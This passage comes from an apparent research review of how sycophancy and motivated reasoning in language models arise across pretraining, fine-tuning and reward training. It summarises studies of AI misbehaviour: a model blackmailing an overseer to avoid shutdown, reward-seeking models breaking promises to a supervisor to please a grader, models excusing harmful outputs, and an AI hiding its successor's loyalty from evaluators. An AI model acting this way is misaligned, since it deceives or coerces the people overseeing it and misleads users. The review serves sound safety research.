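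Over 3,600 trials, adding the profit goal cut the share of responses that recommended telling the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. The share that simply accepted the expert's reassurance rose by 6.8 percentage points. Models also rated the same evidence as less severe. They almost never rated it "low" without the profit goal (0.3%), but did so more often with it.

The models' written reasoning mentioned the risk more than 99% of the time with or without the profit goal, so they weren't overlooking it. The goal changed how they used money as an argument. Without it, 56% of the reasoning traces used profitability as a reason to escalate, for instance because an accident would cost more than an investigation. With the goal, that share fell to 46%, while the share using profitability to dismiss the risk rose from 24% to 36%. This looks a lot like Kunda's account, in which people with different goals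 draw different arguments from the same knowledge. The limit Kunda describes also seems to hold, since every model escalated an unambiguous hazard whatever its goal.

The severity ratings are harder to interpret, as So acknowledges, because a model could have read "severity" as severity for the business. The documents were also ambiguous by design, so a more relaxed rating isn't necessarily wrong. The effect of the profit goal also varied by model. It raised o4-mini's rate of accepting the reassurance by about 21 points but barely affected Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Qwen3.

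A second experiment, with 3,240 trials on four models, addressed the objection that a model told to put profit first is just following instructions. It removed the warning about raising routine matters and varied only the goal.

| Goal in the prompt | Change in how often models accepted the reassurance (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | +9.7 |
| Growth | +9.7 |
| Profit | +8.3 |
| Sound business judgment | +7.2 |
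| Alignment with stakeholders | +6.4 |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 |
| Reasonable diligence | +6.1 |
| Safety only | +0.6 |

In So's view, a model that merely followed instructions would also have become stricter under the safety goal, and it didn't. But if models already put safety first by default, the instruction would add nothing. The result in the middle of the table is also hard to explain as motivated reasoning. "Reasonable diligence" gives a model no motive to judge a risk small, yet it moved judgments almost as much as profit did (though that result narrowly missed statistical significance). Perhaps any paragraph about running a business makes a model read the document the way a manager would.

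### An expert's note

Confirmation bias, a close relative of motivated reasoning, is the tendency to favour evidence for a conclusion one already has in mind, whether or not one wants it to be true. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested for it in judging agents, which are models that check another agent's work with tools, for example by running tests or querying a database. The researchers added one sentence to the prompt, claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached a verdict. This verdict always contradicted the one the judge had reached without the added sentence.

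Across four judges and five datasets, this note led the judges to reverse up to 40% of the verdicts they had got right. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then marked the job as failed anyway. The two Claude judges followed this pattern in 67% and 75% of their harmful reversals, investigating properly, writing down the correct conclusion and then overriding it. The two open-weight judges more often stopped investigating early or made up evidence.

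The judges couldn't know that the note was false, and an expert's opinion is some evidence, but it adds little once a judge has counted the rows itself. Brown and colleagues call the failure "motivated deference", but "deference" seems enough, because nothing in the prompt gave the judge a stake in the verdict. Kunda's reasoners persuade themselves, whereas these judges wrote down the right answer and then gave it up. Gemma similarly gave too much weight to criticism in the study of latitudes. The made-up evidence is closer to motivated reasoning.

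A one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. It also cut the share of wrong verdicts that an earlier review corrected, from 30% to 12%.

### Rewards that conflict with the rules

In all of these experiments, the prompt pushed the model towards a conclusion. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used training to do this instead. They rewarded Llama 3 8B Instruct for one kind of recommendation, such as taking a smaller payoff now over a larger one later, and then gave it principles that required the opposite.

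As training went on, the model broke the principles more often, and its reasoning increasingly distorted them to fit the trained answer. One response chose the immediate payoff and dismissed a principle about long-term value because the larger sum might not be needed in a year. A version rewarded for complying with harmful requests reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and so raise awareness. The pattern appeared whether the rewards favoured risky or safe choices, so it doesn't depend on the goal being bad. Howe and Carroll add that such reasoning can still be faithful if it accurately records a biased weighing of the evidence.

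The evidence comes from one small model, with a single training run for each setting. A model judge scored how motivated the reasoning was on a five-point scale, but one of the researchers also rated 50 examples and was within a point of the judge on 46. In four of the five settings, the prompt also asked the model what it thought the right answer was before it worked through the principles, which could easily lead it to defend that answer. Without that step, the trend was less smooth but usually still there.

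In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught versions of the open model gpt-oss-20b a set of rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm, then rewarded them for answering harmful requests. In 92% of these versions' harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The same kind of argument appeared in only 34% of the harmful answers from the original model after it received the same rewards without the training on rules. So most of the excuses depended on the training on rules as well as the reward.

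### Arguing on cue or wanting something

One reading of this evidence is that models have learned how motivated people argue and argue that way when a prompt calls for it, without having any stake in the outcome. Human text gives them many examples, such as legal briefs, opinion columns and company memos.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) offers some evidence that models' preferences don't motivate them to write better. Seven models chose repeatedly between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and their choices were consistent enough for a fitted ranking to predict 94% of further choices. The researchers then told each model that if its essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Blind judges preferred work done for a high-ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked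 one 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Work done after a plea for effort won 76.8% of comparisons, and work done when the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2%.

The models therefore responded to cues about how to perform, not to outcomes they seemed to prefer. The one exception was work done for a plainly harmful cause, which won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no cause, perhaps because later training had taught the models to avoid such causes. The experiment tested effort rather than bias in reasoning, but a preference too weak to improve an essay is unlikely to bias an argument.

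The other reading is that models acquire something like motives of their own through reward. The best evidence for it comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, without safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents claiming that the grader (the automated process that scores a model's outputs) rewards finishing the task, and another copy on invented documents claiming that it rewards honesty. Each copy then faced a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

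| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Both versions came from the same pretraining, so imitation of human writers can't easily explain the growth. But Højmark and colleagues measured the model's behavior, which isn't quite motivated reasoning. In some transcripts the model openly wrote that it was trying to satisfy the grader, so it was under no illusion of being objective.

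The two readings fit different experiments. Arguing on cue is enough to explain the legal summaries and probably the profit goals, and a model that slants a text only when the prompt asks for it has learned a human skill more than a human bias. Explaining Højmark and colleagues' result requires something the model learned through reward.

The twisted principles in Howe and Carroll's study seem to need both the rewards and an ability the model already had. The rewards pushed the model towards certain answers, but the principles appeared only after training, so the rewards can't have taught it how to argue its way around them. It must have learned that earlier, from human text or from its training as an assistant. If it learned it from human text, the model inherited people's excuses without their motive for making them. Giving the same rewards and principles to a model that had only been pretrained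 would help to settle where the excuses came from, but Howe and Carroll started with a model already trained as an assistant.

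## At which stage of training do these tendencies appear?

Researchers studying sycophancy have tested the same model after pretraining and again after each later stage, a comparison that Howe and Carroll's study lacked. The results count against the usual explanation that models learn to flatter from people's ratings of their replies.

### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the main support for that explanation in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. But all five assistants had been trained on human feedback, so their behaviour alone couldn't show where the habit came from.

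The researchers therefore turned to the ratings. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then predicted the crowdworkers' choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big).$$

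Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature $i$, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much that feature matters, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held out of its training data, about as many as a far larger preference model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply raters preferred. The effect was small, as no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness. When Sharma and colleagues optimised replies against the preference model used to train Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They concluded that human ratings are probably part of the cause, a weaker claim than the usual explanation.

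Their analysis also counts agreement as a match whether or not the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong. They graded how far each reply sided with the user and labelled the user's claims with categories such as valid, invalid and contested. The replies came from the same Anthropic dataset and two others: Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on replies from competing models, and Community Alignment, where people in five countries choose among four replies.

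| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HH-RLHF) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the preference for agreement as weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. That fits the averages, but it fits less well for invalid claims about morals and relationships, the category closest to Marta's quarrel. In Chatbot Arena, raters preferred the more agreeable reply to such claims 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, compared with 14.2 points for valid factual claims. The gap for those moral and relationship claims was only 3.4 points in the Anthropic data and slightly negative in Community Alignment. So some raters reward taking the user's side in a quarrel,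 depending on who they are and what the researchers ask them to judge.

A weak preference can still matter if training amplifies it. In a separate experiment, the researchers had a model judge turn values such as empathy and supportiveness into scoring rules, then used those rules to train a small Llama model for 1,000 steps. Rules that emphasised these values led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rules that suppressed them. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Still, the result suggests that training with a scoring model can make a language model slightly more sycophantic, even if no person rates its replies.

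### An early dispute over base models

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a short biography of a user with a particular opinion, then asked a question on that subject. Larger models were more likely to give the answer the user would give. Models agreed with the user about as often whatever amount of preference training they had, including none, so preference training couldn't easily explain the result. The researchers suggested that this was to be expected, because pretraining text contains many conversations between like-minded people, for example on Reddit.

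The blogger nostalgebraist doubted this, since a base model has no obvious basis for predicting that the "Assistant" in a prompt agrees with everybody. The blogger ran one of the tests on OpenAI's models and got a very different result. The base models agreed with the user only about half the time, while text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 did so more than 90% of the time.

OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning but text-davinci-002 only with supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning wasn't necessary for the high score. Human preferences may still have been necessary, because the fine-tuning examples included model outputs that people had rated highly.

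Both results could be right. A base model continues the kind of text its prompt resembles, and people on some websites mostly agree while people on others mostly argue. A small change to the prompt or the corpus could therefore change the result a lot. Neither company had published its corpus, so outsiders couldn't check this.

### Three model families, stage by stage

Open models allow a better test, because some developers release a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each training stage. Yang and colleagues tested these checkpoints for SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Tulu 3 8B. Tulu 3 8B starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining corpus isn't public.

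They used three tests. In SycEval, a model answers a maths or medical question. If the answer is correct, a second model generates a wrong answer and four arguments for it, ranging from simple disagreement to a made-up journal article. Each argument appears twice, once after the first model's answer and once before the question in a fresh conversation. The score is the share of these trials in which a correct answer changes to a wrong one.

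The second test reuses the biographies from Perez and colleagues, with questions on philosophy, politics and language research. A score of 50% means the model agrees with the user as often as it disagrees. The third is an average of four ELEPHANT scores for validation, indirectness and framing in open-ended replies.

| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
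|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding to arguments (SycEval) | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tulu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Echoing opinions (Perez) | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tulu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy (ELEPHANT) | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
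| | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tulu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine rows, the fine-tuned checkpoint already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained checkpoint. Preference training raised the score in only four of them, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

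That conclusion seems right for these models, but the 92% figure overstates the case. On the opinion test, a model with no tendency to agree would score 50%, and the base models scored about 72%. Tulu 3's score rose 19.9 points between its base and preference-trained versions, and 7.2 of those points, more than a third, came from preference training. Olmo 3 also became more sycophantic on every test during preference training, accounting for three of the four increases.

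The largest late rise came from reinforcement learning, which followed preference training and added 11.7 points to Olmo 3's opinion score, more than half of its total rise since pretraining. The model judge that scores open-ended chat at this stage might give agreement higher scores, but the study didn't separate the judge's effect from that of the rewards for correct answers.

### Yielding to a made-up expert

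The base models look the most sycophantic of all on SycEval, but they received a different kind of prompt. For these models, Yang and colleagues wrote the exchange as a document containing the question, the model's first answer and the objection, followed by the words "Revised Answer:". That label strongly suggests that the answer will change. The later checkpoints saw an ordinary chat without it. When the argument came first, the base model's document opened with a note giving the wrong answer, which a good text predictor might well repeat. So the high scores may be largely an effect of the prompts.

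Splitting the scores by subject also changes the picture.

| Model | Subject | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Maths | 65.6% | 37.0% | 30.7% |
| | Medicine | 66.1% | 86.0% | 83.5% |
| Olmo 3 | Maths | 76.8% | 46.9% | 53.5% |
| | Medicine | 84.1% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| Tulu 3 | Maths | 54.6% | 27.6% | 23.0% |
| | Medicine | 61.2% | 79.6% | 69.9% |

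Fine-tuning made all three models much harder to talk out of a correct maths answer, but it made two of them much easier to talk out of a correct medical one. A likely reason is that a fine-tuned model can redo a school maths problem but can't look up an invented medical article. Preference training then made all three models slightly to moderately less likely to give in on medical questions, the opposite of what the usual explanation predicts.

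The scores also cover only questions that a checkpoint first answered correctly, so the set of questions differs between checkpoints. SmolLM3 had an extra stage of reasoning training between pretraining and fine-tuning, after which it yielded only 24.5% of the time. Fine-tuning then more than doubled that rate.

### Where the comforting tone comes from

The jump in social sycophancy at fine-tuning is much larger than any change at the preference stage. This jump is also hard to measure, because the base models often produced rambling or broken text. The main table counts only their coherent replies, which made up 15% to 48% of the total, depending on the model and the set of prompts. If the base models were more coherent on easier prompts, the comparison is a little unfair.

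Incoherent replies from the base models cannot fully account for the increase in validation after fine-tuning. On Reddit posts where other users had blamed the poster, the base models validated the poster in 5% to 10% of all replies, close to the human commenters' 7%. Among coherent replies alone, the rate was 14% to 20%. After fine-tuning, it was 56% to 74%. Indirectness rose similarly.

By contrast, the base models already accepted the user's framing in 82% to 90% of their replies to these posts, compared with 65% for people. This is the behaviour closest to taking Marta's word for what happened, so it is a better candidate for inheritance than the reassuring tone. But a reply counts as accepting the framing whenever it doesn't question it, so off-topic replies may inflate the base models' rate.

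Preference training had larger effects on the Reddit posts than suggested by the averages in the main table, which leave out the indirectness and framing scores for these posts. It raised indirectness by 18 percentage points in Olmo 3 and 16 in Tulu 3, and lowered Olmo 3's acceptance of the poster's framing by 17. After preference training, Olmo 3 would therefore give someone describing a quarrel vaguer and more comforting advice, but would question their story more often.

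The paired verdicts, where a model judges both sides' versions of a conflict, can't show when side-taking begins. Base Olmo 3 cleared both parties in 98.6% of pairs and base SmolLM3 in 0.1%, because each gave nearly the same verdict whatever the post said. Preference training later cut this rate from 71% to 47% in SmolLM3 but raised it from 81% to 88% in Olmo 3.

### Sycophancy in the training data

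Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data itself. They compared a model's internal activity when its answer agreed with the user and when it disagreed, and took the average difference over 450 questions as a "sycophancy direction" $\hat{v}$. They then scored each training example $x$ by how far it moved the model's activity that way:

$$s(x) = (\bar{a}(x) - \mu) \cdot \hat{v},$$

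where $\bar{a}(x)$ is the average activity on the example and $\mu$ is the average over all the examples they scored.

Fine-tuning and preference data had broadly similar scores, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were also fine-tuning datasets. The researchers take this as a sign that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy during fine-tuning.

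The evidence from Olmo 3 is the weakest part of the study. The dataset that scores highest on the sycophancy direction consists of school maths problems, including one with no flattery in it, where a Mr. Johnson weighs his cows to check a news report. The researchers noticed that high-scoring datasets tend to contain named people and cheerful words, so the direction probably picks up a writing style as well as sycophancy. Pushing Olmo 3 along the direction also barely increased its sycophancy.

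Counting examples is also misleading because preference training teaches a model from the difference between a preferred and a rejected reply, so their average score hardly matters. The preferred replies scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families, which suggests that this stage pushes models slightly towards the direction.

Even if fine-tuning is the main source, human writing may not be the cause. Models that had already been through preference training wrote a sizable portion of the fine-tuning data, and they could have learned to comfort users from human raters and passed the habit on. The usual explanation, preference training, would then be partly right, but the preference training would have happened in the earlier models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, because the developers of those models don't publish their full training methods.

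As a first check, the researchers scored replies that people had written on Reddit. These scored well below the fine-tuning data, but differences in style between people and chatbots could explain the gap. The replies that Reddit users preferred scored higher than the others in only 52% to 53% of pairs. A more direct test would be to fine-tune two copies of one base model on the same requests, one with replies written by people and the other with replies written by a preference-trained model. If only the second copy became more comforting, the web text could hardly be the main source of the tone.

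### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Research on cognitive biases in language models first suggested that they came from fine-tuning, but later work pointed back to pretraining. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. One test measured the certainty effect. People tend to choose a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, but when both probabilities are cut to a quarter (25% and 20%), they tend to choose the larger prize. The bias score is the share of choices for the safer option in the first case minus its share in the second.

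OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.00, text-davinci-002 scored 0.24 and text-davinci-003 scored 0.67. Mistral's score rose from 0.03 to 0.29 with instruction tuning. There were similar increases in belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true.

The base models may have scored low because they handled the questions badly. In another task, davinci picked the last option almost every time, and a model that ignores the content of the options can't show a human-like preference between them. The researchers also scored the models differently, comparing the probabilities of fixed answers for the base models but reading the written answers of the others. When they gave the base version of Mistral a few unrelated examples of the question format, its certainty score rose to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's score without examples. The other base models'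 scores stayed low.

Two years later, Itzhak and colleagues studied the question again by fine-tuning two base models, OLMo-7B (a predecessor of Olmo 3) and Google's T5-11B, on each of two datasets. They called this method "cross-tuning".

| Base model | Fine-tuned on Tulu-2 (conversations) | Fine-tuned on Flan (short language tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Usual pairing | Swapped |
| T5-11B | Swapped | Usual pairing |

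They ran each combination of pretraining and fine-tuning three times and scored each resulting model on 32 biases. If the biases originate in pretraining, models with the same pretraining should have similar scores, and if they originate in fine-tuning, the similarity should be among models with the same fine-tuning.

One measure of this is the silhouette score. For each model, let $a$ be its average distance from the other models in its own group and $b$ its average distance from those in the other group. The score is the average of

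$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

which is near 1 for clearly separate groups and near 0 for groups that overlap. Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014.

The comparison clearly favors pretraining, but 0.104 is still close to zero. Models built on different base models were only about 12% further apart than models built on the same one. The results for individual biases are easier to interpret. With their usual data, OLMo's scores for the certainty effect and one form of belief bias were negative, the reverse of the human pattern, while T5's were positive. After the data swap, most models kept their base model's direction.

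However, T5 is also larger than OLMo, has a different architecture, and was trained to fill gaps in text instead of predicting the next word. Any of these differences could give its fine-tuned versions a shared pattern of biases. Itzhak and colleagues found the same grouping in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned on shared datasets. Those two base models are about the same size and much more alike in design than T5 and OLMo, so size and architecture probably aren't the whole explanation. But their developers haven't published the pretraining corpora, so researchers can't use this comparison to identify what in the text, if anything, explains the difference.

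The two studies are compatible if fine-tuning reveals or strengthens a latent bias from pretraining. Neither establishes the stage at which self-justification appears. Most of the 32 biases come from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, which includes self-serving bias, but the grouping depends on all the scores together, so a single bias could follow the fine-tuning data without changing the overall result.

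### Directions that form early

A behaviour can appear late even if the model learned early on to represent it. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for such representations in 17 checkpoints from Olmo 3's training. They had each checkpoint continue descriptions of a character called Alex, who had either a trait such as sycophancy or its opposite. They kept only the coherent continuations that showed the intended trait, and again took the average difference in internal activity as the trait's direction. Then they steered the model along this direction on neutral prompts and measured whether the trait became stronger.

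Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. They may have formed earlier, when the model's text was still too incoherent to test. They kept changing long afterwards, but those from early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant. The main results also held for Apertus, a multilingual model with different training data, although its earliest available checkpoint was 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

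The researchers also sorted Olmo 3's sycophantic continuations by type. Emotional validation was rare throughout pretraining, and indirectness became less common as pretraining went on. This fits the stage-by-stage results, in which both rise sharply at fine-tuning. However, indirectness did not decline in Apertus.

Their results for preference training are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. After preference training, steering towards sycophancy had less effect on Olmo 3, whereas its ordinary sycophancy scores rose. A model can become harder to steer towards sycophancy while becoming slightly more sycophantic without steering.

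Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates these personas and that later training only adjusts how strongly they show. Their evidence supports this for the model's ability to represent a sycophantic character. It doesn't establish whether the model will behave like that character when a user asks for advice, because the researchers first asked for sycophancy and then pushed the model towards it. The study also didn't examine which parts of the corpus the sycophancy direction came from.

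## Does changing the training text change the tendency?

The most direct test of inheritance is to change the training text and train the model again. Comparing checkpoints can show when a tendency appears, and fine-tuning two base models on the same data can show that pretraining matters, but neither shows what in the corpus causes the tendency. If the only change is to use fairer accounts, and the new model produces fewer self-justifying answers, the slant in the original accounts must have caused the difference.

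It is hard to change the slant of the training text without changing anything else. If researchers delete every web page on which people defend their part in a quarrel, the corpus will have less slant but also far fewer quarrels, so the model may simply know less about quarrels between flatmates. Rewriting the pages keeps the topic the same. For example, researchers could keep Marta's page and add her late payment. But this would make the fair version longer, and a model trained on such pages might learn to write longer answers, which a judge could mistake for fairer ones. Adding a harmless detail to the slanted version, such as the name of the electricity company, would even out the length. Both versions must also describe the same events, or the model trained on fair accounts may just have learned about milder quarrels. Both models also need the same later training, because fine-tuning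 alone can make a model far more comforting.

### "We are" and "They are"

People tend to describe their own group kindly and other groups harshly. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, tested whether 77 models do the same. Each model wrote 2,000 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are", and a separate classifier labelled them positive, neutral or negative. As in the study of rival inventors, the researchers measured favouritism with an odds ratio, here the odds that a "We are" sentence is positive divided by the odds that a "They are" sentence is, adjusted for sentence length and variety of vocabulary. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. A second ratio, for hostility, compares the odds that "They are" and "We are" sentences are negative. The researchers also applied both measures to sentences from four web corpora that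 developers commonly use for pretraining.

| Source of the sentences | Favouritism towards "we" | Hostility towards "they" |
|---|---|---|
| Web corpora | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| 56 models given only the opening words | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ models, before fine-tuning on partisan posts | 1.86 | 1.83 |
| The same models, after fine-tuning on partisan posts | 4.61 | 6.50 |

If 30% of "They are" sentences were positive, an odds ratio of 1.68 would mean that 42% of "We are" sentences were positive, and an odds ratio of 4.61 would mean that 66% were.

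Of the 56 models, 52 favoured "we", and 44 did so about as strongly as the web text. This resemblance doesn't show that the training text caused the bias, so Hu and colleagues changed the text. They fine-tuned the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ models on Twitter posts by American Republicans and Democrats, which greatly increased both biases. To test whether the slanted sentences were responsible, they fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 again after removing half or all of the positive "We are" sentences, the negative "They are" sentences, or both.

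Removing half of the slanted sentences made little difference. Removing all of both kinds reduced the biases to roughly the level of the original GPT-2 or lower, and favouritism towards "we" almost disappeared. If the same holds for self-justification, filtering that misses many of the slanted accounts may barely change the model.

This experiment comes close to testing whether models inherit a group's flattering account of itself. People wrote the training text, and the filter removed slanted sentences without removing the subject of politics. But the filter removed the same kind of sentence that the test counted. A model that sees no cheerful "We are" sentences in its last stage of training will naturally write fewer of them, and it might still give a one-sided account of a party's record. Nobody checked the facts, so a favourable sentence may also be true. Many "We are" sentences come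 from company web pages, and "They are" can refer to objects, such as shoes, rather than people.

Hu and colleagues found weaker biases in preference-trained models than in their base versions. However, most chat models can't simply continue a sentence, so the researchers gave them a longer prompt containing a passage of web text. The longer prompt may account for some of the difference. One model that could handle both prompts showed much less bias with the longer one, while another showed more.

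### Training from scratch

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models because training new ones on different corpora would have cost too much. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did train new models, each of which took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. They studied what people write about AI, much of which, from science fiction to safety research, describes AI systems that deceive people or seize power. If a model learns from this writing how an AI behaves, it could make the predictions come true.

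The four models each had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model received the text unchanged. For a second, the researchers used a blocklist to remove writing about AI, along with unflattering portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. The other two received the unchanged text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of invented documents, roughly 1% of the total. One set of documents showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, and the other showed them behaving badly.

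Language models wrote these documents from 2,671 test questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The documents took many forms, including news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots. Each described an AI in a situation similar to the one in the question, what it chose and why it rejected the alternative.

The test had 4,174 questions, each offering one acceptable action and one "misaligned" action, which served the AI's own ends against the wishes of the people in charge. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. The researchers did not use 1,503 of the questions, drawn from textbooks, when writing the documents, so that they could see whether any effect would spread to new situations. The table shows how often each base model chose the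 misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Questions used to write the documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The fairest comparison is between the two models with added documents, because both received the same amount of extra text on the same subjects. They differed by 42 percentage points on the questions used to write the documents and by 34 points on the textbook questions. These gaps are strong evidence that how a corpus portrays a kind of character can change how a model behaves when it plays that character.

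The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. Even after training on millions of documents in which an AI took the misaligned action, the model scored 51%. It could have been choosing at random, which would give a score of 50%. The bad examples also had no effect on the textbook questions.

Removing writing about AI did lower the score, and this was the only part of the study that varied the human-written text. But the blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, which included far more than negative portrayals of AI. The filtered model also knew less about AI in general, so its lower score can't be attributed specifically to removing those portrayals. Deleting every page about quarrels would create the same problem, because the model would also know less about quarrels in general.

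### What survives later training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same later training, using Olmo 3's data for supervised fine-tuning and its method of preference training. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one with unchanged text. The gap shrank from 36 points to 25 but was still large.

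The model trained on bad examples ended up less misaligned than the one trained on unchanged text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to represent bad behaviour clearly may be easier to train away from it. The good examples may have worked partly for a related reason, since they often showed an AI considering the misaligned action before rejecting it. If the same applies to excuses, removing them all from the training text could make a model worse at recognising them. It might be better to keep Marta's account and add others in which people admit their part.

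Timing also mattered. Adding the good examples only during the last 1% of base training gave a score of 15.2% after later training, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. Examples of either kind affected the base models more when they came late. Text seen near the end of training may therefore have more influence than the same text scattered through pretraining, so results from fine-tuning, such as those from Hu and colleagues' partisan posts, may not apply to ordinary web pages.

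The study had only one training run per condition, so it couldn't measure how much the scores vary by chance, although a difference of 42 points is unlikely to be noise. In every question, the model chose between two options rather than carrying out a task. The later training also left out reinforcement learning, which can change a model a great deal. Training on the good examples lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points.

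### Reasons and stories

Anthropic has tested similar documents on much more capable models, in experiments that included reinforcement learning. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In their tests, an AI agent with a strong goal finds an unethical way to achieve it. In one scenario, the agent learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person in charge of the shutdown is having an affair.

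Some models blackmailed Kyle, and their reasoning could sound much like a person's excuse. In one example, the model called the blackmail "an ethical gray area" and then argued that its duty to serve American interests justified it. Kutasov and colleagues measured how often models misbehaved, not how often they made excuses, but in part of their work they varied the reasons given in the training data while keeping the behavior the same.

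They first fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it. This only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. They then generated new replies in which the assistant still resisted but also reasoned about its values, and misbehaviour fell to about 3%. Cutting all the datasets to 8,000 conversations gave similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

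Sonnet 4 did as well after training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice, compared with about 85 million for the best result from conversations that resembled the test. The advice-trained model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the reasoning was again crucial. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its "constitution" (Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why), the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

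Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents that looked more like pretraining text than these example conversations did. Some discussed the constitution, and others were stories about AI characters behaving admirably. The stories narrated the characters' thoughts as well as their actions, including how they handled self-criticism. Training on a large set of both kinds cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. In a separate experiment with a Haiku-sized model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless.

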